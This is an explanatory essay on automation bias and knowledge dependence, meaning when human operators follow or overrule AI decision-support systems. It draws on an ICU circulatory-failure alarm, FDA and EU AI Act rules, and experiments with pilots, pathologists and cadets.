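# Automation bias and knowledge dependence: when overruling an AI system becomes morally costly for its operator

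## The operator, the recommendation and the power to overrule

A decision-support system is software that recommends, scores or warns, and leaves the final decision to a person. That person, the operator, may be a doctor reading an alert, a judge reading a risk score, a pilot, or an officer choosing a target. Operators comply with the system when they act as it recommends, and overrule it when they act against its recommendation.

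Psychologists studying what happens to the operator's power to overrule in practice have focused on automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's cue, or its silence, when accessible evidence points the other way. Philosophers have focused on epistemic dependence, or knowledge dependence, which is having good reason to accept a claim from a source while being unable to assess the claim oneself. The two problems overlap when the system is usually more accurate than its operator, the operator cannot check it in the time available, and a wrong choice may seriously harm someone. Some philosophers hold that overruling the system then becomes a moral risk that nobody could justify at the time. Others think it is simply rational to defer to the more reliable source.

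*Artificial Intelligence in Adult Cardiovascular Medicine and Surgery*, a January 2026 review, counts AI early-warning systems among the most influential innovations in care after surgery. However, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that general-purpose AI is used very unevenly across the world, in healthcare and other sectors. For public and institutional decisions, the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists exam scoring, the sorting of job applications and credit scoring among the uses that European law treats as high-risk.

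### Support and automation

Engineers have experimented with ventilators that adjust themselves to the patient and may soon manage the whole process of taking a patient off the machine, without needing anyone's agreement. A decision-support version of the same software would notify the doctor that the patient looked ready and leave the decision to the doctor. Both versions could use the same predictive model, but only the second requires a person to act before anything happens to the patient, and that difference shrinks if the person always agrees.

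Regulators have had to define where decision support ends. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did so in guidance of 29 January 2026, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces. The guidance explains which software is not regulated as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must inform or influence a clinician's decision without replacing or directing the clinician's judgment. It must also let the clinician independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on the software.

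Whether the FDA enforces its device rules can depend on how soon the predicted event would occur. The agency does not intend to enforce them against a program that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it remains a regulated device. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), reports the FDA's view that software for time-critical decisions may not allow independent review, and adds that the agency has not defined "time-critical". On this view, a clinician can have full authority over a decision but lack the time to exercise it independently. Device regulation gives the FDA oversight of such software but does not specify what clinicians should do when they disagree with it.

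### Why a person stays in charge

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build and supply them so that human overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, and disregard, override or reverse it (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of July 2026). The article mentions automation bias by name. For remote biometric identification, it also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027, after a 16-month extension (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026).

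The article's stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks that persist after every other safeguard. Somebody should be there to catch errors, but people can do this only if they bring something the system lacks. A nurse may know that a sensor has slipped off, for example, and a loan officer may know that an applicant's income fell because of parental leave. The philosopher Benjamin Lange (2025) builds an argument for oversight on this point in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. Lange holds that users should add an AI output to their own reasons and not let it replace them, partly because users who stop weighing evidence lose the skill.

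An operator can catch an error only if there is a correct answer, and some decisions also depend on what people value. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. A well-tested system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor prefers close monitoring without drugs. Clinical guidelines leave room for discretion, and the patient, after bad experiences with blood thinners, is afraid of bleeding. It is partly up to the patient how much bleeding risk to accept in exchange for protection against clots. Software can take preferences as an input, as a treatment planner among the FDA's examples does, but someone still has to find out what the patient wants and notice when the options on the screen do not match those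 wishes.

Institutions also want someone to be accountable for the outcome. Pozzi and colleagues connect accountability with being able to reconstruct for the patient why a treatment was chosen. A doctor who can say only that the system advised it gives a reason for trusting the system but tells the patient very little about their own case. An institution can easily meet this demand formally by naming a responsible person without giving that person any way to check anything.

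The Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven saw this difficulty long before the present generation of AI. In an abstract titled *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, he used the term "epistemic empowerment" for the upgrading of human reasoning and decision-making by computers. Empowered users reach conclusions that they could not have reached alone. He worried that their "cognitive reach exceeds their moral grasp", meaning that they know more than they can answer for. He started from an ideal he found in Kant and Mill, that people should think for themselves, and held that a moral person owes others an account of what they did on the basis of that thinking. A user who cannot reconstruct the grounds for a conclusion cannot properly think for themselves or account for acting on it.

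Doctors have long relied on laboratory tests they could not repeat themselves, so dependence on instruments cannot be the whole problem. A test result still leaves the doctor to decide what to do. The problem grows as the machine's output comes closer to the decision itself. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes much the same gap in current AI, where the work of knowing moves from people to systems but accountability does not.

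### Four outcomes

If the system is either right or wrong, and the operator either complies or overrules, a decision can end in four ways.

| | The system is right | The system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator complies** | A good decision | An error that the operator had the power to stop |
| **The operator overrules** | A mistake made out of good advice | An error caught |

The table should also include cases where a warning system gives no alert. The absence of an alert is in effect a recommendation to carry on, so an operator who carries on while the patient gets worse has complied with a wrong recommendation.

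On accuracy alone, the case for having an operator depends entirely on the bottom row. Overruling improves results if correcting the system's errors prevents more harm than rejecting its good advice causes. An operator who never overrules does not change the system's accuracy, but may still explain decisions to those affected and take the blame for them.

The table is a simplification because, as Pozzi and colleagues point out, the doctor and the system may both be wrong or both be partly right. In their lung-clot case, a short course of blood thinners lies between the full dose and no drug, and might turn out better than either. An observer also cannot always tell afterwards which outcome occurred. If a doctor treats a patient after a warning and the patient stays well, the treatment may have worked or the warning may have been false. This problem arises in the evaluation of a real system,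 which serves here as a running example.

### A doctor and an alarm in intensive care

Hyland, Faltys and colleagues (2020), in *Early prediction of circulatory failure in the intensive care unit*, built a system that warns of circulatory failure. They defined the condition as a raised level of lactate in the blood, which can mean that tissues are short of oxygen, together with either low blood pressure or the use of drugs that support the circulation. The researchers wanted to give intensive-care staff fewer and better warnings, because staff already face large numbers of measurements and of alarms from single monitors, many of them uninformative.

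*Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (Hyland, Faltys and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, describes the mechanism in full. The researchers trained the model on records from a Swiss university hospital in Bern. Every five minutes it uses 500 features drawn from 112 variables to score the patient's risk of circulatory failure within the next eight hours. When the score passes a threshold, the system raises an alarm. It then raises no further alarm for half an hour, to avoid repeats. At the threshold the researchers chose, it caught 90 per cent of episodes, and about 30 per cent of its alarms were correct. In the published version, it raised 0.05 alarms per patient per hour, or one every 20 hours.

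So about seven in ten alarms were not followed by circulatory failure, and a doctor who doubted a random alarm would be right more often than not. Acting on the alarm could still be the better policy. If timely action averts a harm H and needless action imposes a burden C, acting is better on average when 0.3 × H is greater than 0.7 × C, or when H is more than about 2.3 times C. A bedside examination easily meets this condition, but a risky drug might not. The true share of correct alarms is probably higher than 30 per cent, because Hyland and colleagues had to count an alarm as false whenever treatment had prevented the failure it predicted.

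Pozzi and van den Hoven (2023), in *Physicians' Professional Role in Clinical Care*, treat this system as an example of what van den Hoven calls an artificial epistemic niche, a workplace that depends on specialised knowledge and where people do a particular task, such as diagnosis, through a computer system. They argue that doctors have a prima facie moral reason to follow such software, one that holds unless something outweighs it, because the software is arguably the most advanced help available. Doctors could justify departing from its output only on solid grounds that are independent of the system. At the bedside, they often cannot check the output against such grounds, because the system's workings are opaque to its users and the decision is urgent.

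The real system fits their description only in part, and the version in which doctors have minutes to decide is a thought experiment based on it. The system flagged 82 per cent of episodes more than two hours ahead, which its builders thought would give doctors enough time to evaluate the patient. It was also a prototype, and Inselspital, the Bern hospital where the data originated, said in its *Media release AI in ICU* that clinical studies still had to demonstrate its reliability before everyday use.

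Suppose a hospital has used a successor of this system for years, and it has proved better than the hospital's doctors at predicting circulatory failure. It now raises an alarm for a patient whom the doctor on duty has just examined and believes to be stable. The patient needs drugs within minutes if the alarm is right, but the drugs will endanger the patient without helping if it is wrong. The screen shows a risk score and the measurements that contributed most to it, and there is no time for another blood test or a call to a colleague.

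The doctor's own knowledge could matter a great deal. Only 8.1 per cent of the original system's alarms were correct in neurosurgical patients, against 30 per cent in other patients. Hyland and colleagues' suggested explanation is that doctors often keep neurosurgical patients' blood pressure deliberately high to protect the brain, and that a brain injury or operation can itself raise lactate. A patient may therefore meet the definition of circulatory failure while the circulation is sound. A doctor who knew this would have a definite reason to doubt an alarm for a neurosurgical patient, and a stronger one than a doctor who merely felt that the patient looked well. Neither could tell from the risk score alone how good their reason for doubt was. Some newer systems aim to show more of how they reach their warnings. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, a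 2026 paper, describes one whose builders turned its models into decision rules that clinicians can relate to the body's workings.

### The puzzle of the better system

A more accurate system makes the operator's position easier in most cases, because complying turns out well. But it also makes each decision to overrule harder to defend, as some invented numbers show.

Suppose an operator objects to 80 per cent of a system's wrong recommendations and, by mistake, to 5 per cent of its right ones. Even if the operator stays equally good at spotting errors, a smaller share of the objections will be correct as the system becomes more accurate. That share is 64 per cent if the system errs in one case in ten, 14 per cent if it errs in one in a hundred, and below 2 per cent if it errs in one in a thousand.

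It is optimistic to assume that operators stay equally good at spotting errors as the system improves. Developers tend to remove the obvious errors first, so those that remain are more likely to look like sound recommendations. The remaining errors are also so rare that an operator gets little practice in recognising them. A doctor who sees a bad alarm only once every few years may not learn from it the way a doctor who sees one every week does.

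Overruling the system also looks worse than complying when someone later reads the case file. If the doctor overrules a correct alarm and the patient dies, the file contains a warning from a proven system and the name of the person who ignored it. If the doctor complies with a false alarm and the drugs do harm, the file shows that the doctor followed the best available advice. If the doctor rightly overrules a false alarm, the patient is well, but often nothing in the file shows that the doctor prevented harm.

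The arithmetic is a good argument for deference, because an operator who wants the best results on average should comply almost every time. But an operator who complies every time catches no errors, and catching errors was a main reason for appointing one. Much depends on how well the operator can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. If the same operator objected to only one right recommendation in a thousand, 89 per cent of the objections would be correct, even against a system that errs once in a hundred cases. That level of accuracy requires evidence about the case that does not come from the system, and the doctor in the example has a few minutes to find it.

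## What automation bias is, and what it is not

Psychologists began studying automation bias in the 1990s, first in pilots and later in doctors and control-room staff. They largely agree on the standard examples but disagree about whether the typical operator fails to look at the contrary evidence or looks at it and sides with the machine. The answer affects how much blame the operator deserves and what might help prevent the error.

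### Two kinds of error and three definitions

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) illustrates both kinds of error with examples from aviation. In a 1992 simulator study, pilots faced an engine fire and an automated checklist that recommended shutting down the wrong engine. Most of them made a commission error by complying, although other instruments contradicted the checklist. An omission error can occur without any recommendation. For example, a pilot relying on the autopilot may fail to correct a drift in altitude because no alert has sounded, even though the altimeter reading plainly differs from the flight plan.

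In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and Heers defined automation bias as the omission and commission errors people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, in this case relying on the cue instead of checking the instruments. Under a strict reading of this definition, the bias is a class of errors. If an operator accepts a hundred recommendations without reading them and one is wrong, only that acceptance counts as automation bias, even though the operator behaved the same way each time.

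M. L. Cummings, writing in 2004 about decision support under time pressure, put more weight on the contrary evidence. She defined automation bias as occurring when someone "disregards or does not search for contradictory information" because they have accepted the computer's solution as correct. Her definition therefore includes people who have seen the evidence but disregarded it. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey included a cause in their definition, describing automation bias, together with complacency, as "conscious or unconscious responses of the human operator induced by overtrust".

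Some operators show automation bias under one definition but not another. A tired nurse who thinks the software mediocre, but skips a check to save time, fits Mosier and colleagues' definition but not Parasuraman and Manzey's, because she does not overtrust the software. A radiologist who studies a scan, disagrees with the software and then gives way to it easily fits Cummings's definition. The radiologist less clearly fits Mosier and colleagues', because he or she may not have replaced vigilant information seeking with a shortcut.

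All these views, according to Jovchevski and colleagues, require some evidence against the cue before an error counts as automation bias. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction when nothing in the cockpit contradicts it has made an error without showing any bias. Current usage is often looser. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) describe the bias as a tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. "Over-rely" implies that the reliance was excessive, which is hard to judge without a standard for how much reliance would have been right.

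### Saved effort or too much trust

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick argued in 2000 that automation bias comes mainly from people saving mental effort. People tend to think as little as a task allows, and a cue that is usually right spares them the work of checking. If this is the cause, most operators who make commission errors will not have looked at the contrary evidence. The rival explanation is overtrust. An operator who thinks too highly of the system may look at the gauges, see that their readings conflict with it, and conclude that the gauges are wrong.

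In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka tried to separate the two explanations. Students read scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges gave conflicting information. In one, a pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. The students learned how often each source was right and then chose which engine to shut down, over 18 variations of the odds and the danger. If people discount information because it does not come from a computer, the students should have favoured the computer even when they could see both sources. On average they did not, and most chose whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that the commission errors in her team's earlier experiments arose because people had not checked.

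The scenarios cannot support so strong a conclusion. Overtrust means misjudging how reliable a system is, and the students had nothing to misjudge because they were given the reliabilities in writing. The result does count against a general preference for machines as such, although the average for the aircraft scenario masked a split between two groups, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges.

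In two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power plant, students often favoured a source that called for action over one that called for carrying on as normal, especially if acting was safe or doing nothing was dangerous. In the team's earlier experiments, the automated aid had typically recommended acting while the gauges indicated no need to act, so some of what looked like deference to a machine may have been a preference for acting.

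Another experiment in Skitka's report is harder to explain by overtrust. Students worked with a monitoring aid that gave correct directions 94 per cent of the time, but on average they estimated the figure at about 82 per cent. They still followed most of its wrong directions, although they knew that the gauges contradicting it were always accurate, as one would expect of people saving effort. But beliefs about the aid also mattered, since students who thought that it made them more accurate, or that it had taken over responsibility for the task, made more errors of both kinds.

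There is separate evidence that people can trust a machine too much. Jovchevski and colleagues cite work by Dzindolet and others (2002) in which participants expected an automated aid to do far better than a human one before they used either. Participants trusted the aid more when they were told why it might err, even when they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

Each explanation may be correct for different workplaces. Skitka and colleagues found that believing computers are superior strongly predicted compliance when the contradicting data were easy to see. Attention and effort mattered more when the data took work to find. Operators could therefore make the same commission error for different reasons, depending on whether they watch one clear screen or forty cluttered ones.

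A third possibility is that operators look at the evidence against an aid's advice without taking it in. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed its faults. The students had to click on a reading to see it, so the researchers knew which readings each student had checked. Of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to refute it. Students who caught the error had spent longer than usual on the readings that contradicted the diagnosis, while those who missed it had not.

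In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each participant had decided and asked what they had just seen. They concluded that commission errors can come from incomplete checking, from discounting a contrary reading, or from checking without paying attention. Asking much later might have been less reliable, since Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who described their decisions afterwards were likely to "remember" expected cues that had never been there. An operator's sincere report of having checked the instruments is therefore weak evidence of what they took in.

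### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues turn the dispute about causes into a distinction between two forms of the bias. In weak automation bias, operators follow the system without consulting accessible evidence against it. In strong automation bias, they follow it even after attending to that evidence. "Weak" and "strong" describe how far the operator engages with the evidence, not how much harm results.

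Either form of bias can lead to either kind of error. A pilot whose altitude is drifting makes an omission error through weak bias if they never glance at the altimeter, and through strong bias if they notice the discrepancy but reason that the autopilot would have given a warning if anything were wrong.

The distinction matters because the two pilots failed in different ways. When the stakes are high, weak bias looks like negligence, because the operator should have checked and did not. Jovchevski and colleagues describe strong bias as deference, meaning that the operator treats another's judgment as more credible than their own simply because of its source. They argue that such deference also damages the operator's autonomy. The remedies differ too, since an instruction to check the gauges may help a negligent pilot but does little for one who has checked them and believed the autopilot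 instead.

Manzey and colleagues' 11 students do not fit neatly into either category. They made the required check, so calling them negligent seems harsh, but they did not weigh the contrary readings and decide against them. They are probably closer to weak bias, since the evidence played no part in their decision. A hospital or airline that judged its staff by which screens they had opened would consider them diligent.

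Both forms require the contrary evidence to be accessible. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible only if the operator can recognise it as contradicting the cue "with optimal cognitive effort given role-appropriate expertise". It is not enough that the information exists somewhere in the system or that a procedure permits the operator to look it up. If poor design or a heavy workload makes the evidence unreasonably hard to reach, the error is not automation bias.

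Under this condition, the same mistake can be bias in one person and not in another. An intensive-care specialist can be expected to know about the false alarms that follow brain surgery, but a newly qualified doctor may not know that the operation is a reason to doubt the alarm. The phrase "optimal cognitive effort" is less helpful, because nobody sustains optimal effort through a twelve-hour shift. A fairer test would be the effort a competent person could sustain in that job, though someone still has to decide what the job may reasonably demand.

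### Complacency, overload and obedience

Parasuraman and Manzey define complacency as detecting a system's malfunctions less well than the same person would under manual control. It concerns monitoring a process that a machine runs, whereas automation bias concerns how a person responds to a machine's advice or the absence of it. The two overlap in weak bias, because failing to cross-check a diagnosis is much like failing to monitor an autopilot. Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably for simplicity, but note that researchers remain divided.

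Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, object to the word "complacency" because it suggests contentment and puts the operator at fault. They point to work by Wickens and Dixon, who argued that operators may know a tool is unreliable and still rely on it to save their attention for other tasks. That can be a sensible use of limited attention, and it is reasonable to skip checks that would not have changed the decision. Manzey and colleagues' students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, and on average still opened more than 90 per cent of those they needed to verify a diagnosis.

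Overload can produce the same errors without deference. Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast cancer screening. The software made some readers miss cancers on some images, including some who said they distrusted it. One of several explanations the researchers propose is that a more sensitive tool usually marks more harmless spots, and the radiologist has to rule out each one. This leaves less time and concentration for the rest of the image, where the tool may have missed a tumour. The radiologist then overlooks the tumour because of the software, but without having accepted anything it indicated.

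Two of their other routes do involve giving weight to the absence of a mark from the software. In the first, a radiologist may decide to recall a patient for more tests, then change the decision on seeing that the software has marked nothing. This is strong automation bias, and the radiologist could recognise it as a breach because the procedure for using the tool forbids it. In the second, which is subtler, a radiologist who would once have recalled a patient over a borderline spot may now wait to see whether the software marks it. The standard for what counts as suspicious has risen, perhaps without the radiologist noticing.

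Obedience to an institution also differs from automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers did not think risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because the tools reduced the personal and professional risk of a decision. They also mention American doctors who hesitate to depart from NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, for fear of being marked as overprescribers. These people may see the contrary evidence and judge it correctly. One way to tell them apart from biased operators is to ask what they would do if nobody could punish them for overruling the system. A judge who complied out of fear would then overrule the score, while one who overtrusted it would still comply. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that the distinction can become less clear over time, because people who never gain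 by questioning a system may stop thinking critically about it.

The Lavender targeting system, which the Israel Defense Forces used during the Gaza war to process large volumes of data and list potential targets, is a harder case. Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that analysts frequently approved these targets with minimal scrutiny, sometimes within a few seconds. Others have since described this as automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues reject that label to the extent that the analysts had no time to verify a target or to act on what they found. They call the resulting killings wrongful use or malicious misuse of a decision-support system.

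Their classification usefully directs attention to whoever set the pace rather than to the analysts' psychology. Cummings's definition would give a different result, because an analyst who approves a target without searching for contrary information seems to meet it, whatever the reason. But even on Jovchevski and colleagues' own terms, the fact that analysts took only a few seconds doesn't show whether they were biased. They had no realistic access to contrary evidence if commanders imposed the pace, but their haste was itself a symptom of bias if they could have taken longer and saw no need to. Commanders may also have allowed so little time because they overtrusted the system, in which case overtrust would have caused the errors even though no analyst was biased.

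The same authors do connect automation bias with the US Army's Patriot missile system, which hit a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 Iraq war, killing three aircrew. Missile crews also have little time to decide. The difference may be that the Patriot operators had already noticed some of their displays were wrong, so they had contrary evidence without searching for it.

### Whether deference to a better judge is a bias

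Many people who follow a system against their own first opinion do so because they trust it more than themselves. If the system has earned that trust, following it seems rational, and it is odd to call a rational choice a bias. On this objection, strong automation bias would describe only people who feel sure the system is wrong and follow it anyway, and a sceptic may doubt that many such people exist.

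The objection applies to the experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues treat as a close match for strong bias. Rosbach and others (2025) asked 28 pathologists to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI system's advice. In 67 cases the pathologists replaced their own estimate with the system's. The change made the estimate worse in 38 cases and better in 29, and Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as automation bias. The experiment did not control for how confident the pathologists were, so some of them may have switched because they were unsure.

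Jovchevski and colleagues reply that operators' confidence in their own judgment may cause overtrust but does not belong in its definition. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and too high when it exceeds that.

They add the case of a loan officer assessing a small business whose income varies in an unusual but legitimate way. The officer thinks the applicant is probably creditworthy and rates their confidence at two out of four, but an AI scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data include too few gig workers, but defers to it anyway, citing its generally good record. The authors say that if the decision turns out to be wrong, it was biased, however little confidence the officer had.

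The case shows that low confidence cannot excuse every act of deference. The officer has a specific reason to think that the system's record does not carry over to this applicant, but dismisses that reason by citing the same record. This does not mean the officer should have trusted their own opinion, since they might be even worse than the system at judging gig workers. But a loan decision can usually wait a day, so the officer could have asked for more bank statements or a second opinion.

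The reply is less successful as a general answer to the objection, because calibrated trust in a system does not settle whether to defer to it. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80 per cent of the time, the operator knows this, and the two make their mistakes independently. The system will be right in about 73 per cent of their disagreements if the operator is right 60 per cent of the time, but in only about 31 per cent if the operator is right 90 per cent of the time. Trust is calibrated in both cases, but only the less accurate operator should defer. An operator's confidence therefore matters to the extent that it reflects their accuracy, and the objection is correct about people who know that they are less accurate than the system.

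The outcome of a single case cannot reveal a bias either. A pathologist may have reasoned the same way in one of the 29 changes that went well as in one of the 38 that went badly. The 67 changes did slightly more harm than good overall, but chance could easily produce a gap of nine. A pattern over many decisions would be better evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues come close to this view elsewhere in their paper. They accept that one mistake need not lower anyone's trust in a system, but they criticize operators who keep deferring as its errors accumulate.

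There is some evidence that people follow a machine against their own firm opinion. Klingbeil and others (2024) ran a game in which players had to judge whether a partner would cooperate. Among players who thought it very likely that the partner would not, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, and 44 per cent cooperated when they were encouraged to by advice labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. The cases that the sceptic says are missing therefore do seem to exist, although a game with strangers is very different from work in a hospital or a bank.

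Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system clearly outperforms people at a task whose results they cannot check in a reasonable time. The intensive-care doctor with minutes to act may well be in that position. If the doctor's only reason to doubt the alarm is an impression that the patient looks stable, and the system has proved the better predictor, it is reasonable to defer. If the patient has just had brain surgery and the doctor knows how that can affect lactate, the doctor's position is much closer to the loan officer's. Complying only because the system is usually right would then be strong automation bias.

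## Experiments on people who follow wrong advice

To test for automation bias, researchers usually give people a task, supply advice that is sometimes wrong, and count how often they follow the wrong advice. People also make mistakes without advice, so researchers need to compare this count with a baseline, such as the answers of an unaided group, the answers the same people gave before they saw the advice, or their responses to the same advice from a human.

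### From the cockpit to the clinic

The 1992 simulation of an engine fire compared pilots who used an automated checklist with pilots who used a paper one. According to the figures usually quoted, 75 per cent of the pilots with the automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 per cent of those with the paper one. An emergency with conflicting signs misleads some pilots with either checklist, so only the difference of 50 percentage points can count as an effect of the automation.

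In 2017, David Lyell and colleagues asked 120 medical students to prescribe drugs for fictitious patients on a simulated electronic prescribing system, which gave correct alerts, wrong alerts or none. Correct alerts helped the students catch prescribing errors. But when the system failed to flag an error, students missed it more often than they did when working without alerts, and many also acted on false alarms.

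Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists with little, moderate or long experience to grade mammograms for signs of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. When the suggested grade was wrong, radiologists at all levels of experience graded fewer images correctly, although the most experienced lost the least accuracy.

### Correct judgments overturned by wrong advice

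In a stricter measure, each person answers twice, first without the advice and then with it. Researchers count only the cases in which the person changes a right answer to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice. This excludes mistakes the person had already made before seeing the advice. Goddard and colleagues proposed the measure in a 2012 review of clinical software, and medical researchers call such a case a negative consultation.

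Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, applied it to their experiment on pathologists' estimates of the percentage of tumour cells in images. Each participant judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged the same images with an estimate from a working AI system. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 per cent as the true value, because one DNA sequencing method needs at least that share of tumour cells.

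Wrong advice overturned 38 correct judgments in the 560 estimates that the 28 participants made with the AI's help, or about 7 per cent. Goddard and colleagues had found rates of 6 to 11 per cent in other medical specialties.

The 7 per cent figure understates how persuasive the wrong advice was. It is a share of all 560 estimates, but advice could overturn a correct judgment only when the pathologist was right at first and the AI was wrong. If that happened 150 times, for example, the pathologists abandoned a correct judgment in a quarter of those cases. On the other hand, some of the 38 changes might have happened without any advice. Estimates of tumour cells are known to vary, and a pathologist who says 27 per cent one day may say 23 per cent a fortnight later. No group judged the images twice without the AI, so there is no way to subtract this variation.

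There were 19 overturned judgments with the countdown and 19 without it. But the final estimates in those cases missed the true value by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it. This difference is only suggestive, because there were so few cases and the errors varied widely within each group.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also recorded answers before and after the advice. They compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, aged 25 or younger and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds,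 where the picture contained enough information to find the right answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent.

These percentages again include trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for differences such as age and familiarity with AI, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The same behaviour can look twice as common when the rate is calculated differently. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calculates "detrimental adherence" only from trials with wrong advice and "detrimental override" only from trials with right advice. These rates are easier to compare between experiments because planting more errors does not by itself raise or lower them.

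Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' better results, but say they cannot prove it. The groups also differed in other ways. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. In the practice rounds, the public identified only 52 per cent of aircraft correctly, which is close to guessing and gave them good reason to take advice, while the cadets identified 77 per cent. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice aircraft are a crude test of skill.

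Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. This conclusion looks unsafe because they counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it, and they seem to have included people who had agreed with it from the start. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, received right advice and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected the advice. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, there would be about 519 trials with advice if none were excluded, and the analysis covers 516.

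### Better averages and new errors

An experiment can show both that advice improves people's accuracy on average and that it leads them into errors they would not otherwise have made. Suppose people answer 80 per cent of questions correctly on their own, 95 per cent with right advice and 50 per cent with wrong advice. If the advice is right nine times in ten, they will answer 90.5 per cent correctly overall, even though their accuracy falls by 30 percentage points when the advice is wrong. Their overall accuracy falls below 80 per cent only if the advice is right less than two-thirds of the time. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, reports that in experiments from the Wharton School, AI raised people's accuracy when it was correct and significantly lowered it when it was not.

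The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study also did better on average when they had the AI's estimate. Their typical distance from the true value fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Practice may account for part of the gain, since everyone worked alone in the first round and with the AI in the second.

The two results also depend on different measures. For a sample with 26 per cent tumour cells, a pathologist might first estimate 36 per cent, see an AI estimate of 12 per cent, and settle halfway between them, at 24 per cent. The pathologist's error would shrink from ten points to two, but the estimate would fall below the 25 per cent threshold, so the case would count as a correct judgment overturned by wrong advice. Which measure matters more depends on how the estimate is used. For a laboratory deciding whether a sample is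 fit for sequencing, it is whether the estimate falls on the correct side of the threshold.

Researchers measure how far people move towards advice with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of the ratio and found an average of 0.51. Taking the midpoint of two estimates is sensible if they are about equally good and err independently, so the pathologists treated the AI roughly as they might reasonably have treated an equally skilled colleague. People usually give human advice less weight, about 0.3. The pathologists moved towards both the AI's good and poor estimates, but less towards the poor ones.

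*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found a different trade-off. Its 2,784 participants, recruited online, checked greenhouse-gas figures from company reports. Each saw ten tables, each with a value supposedly extracted by AI, and had to say whether the value was correct. The researchers had in fact written the values themselves, including the deliberate errors. Some participants only had to mark a wrong value as wrong, while others also had to type in the right one.

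Participants who had to supply the right value made fewer corrections and let more errors through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this result as evidence that people correct AI less when correcting it takes effort. But these participants also rejected fewer correct values, and their overall accuracy on this task was slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66, though the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics.

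Many of the missed errors probably had little to do with deference. Participants caught 82 per cent of mistyped figures and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. In one table, the suggested value was right but looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with those rules, and only 21 per cent of participants judged it correctly. Participants still did better than if they had accepted every value, which would have scored 43 per cent because four of the seven scored values were wrong. Beck and colleagues had no group working without suggestions, so they could not tell whether seeing the supposed AI values helped or harmed performance.

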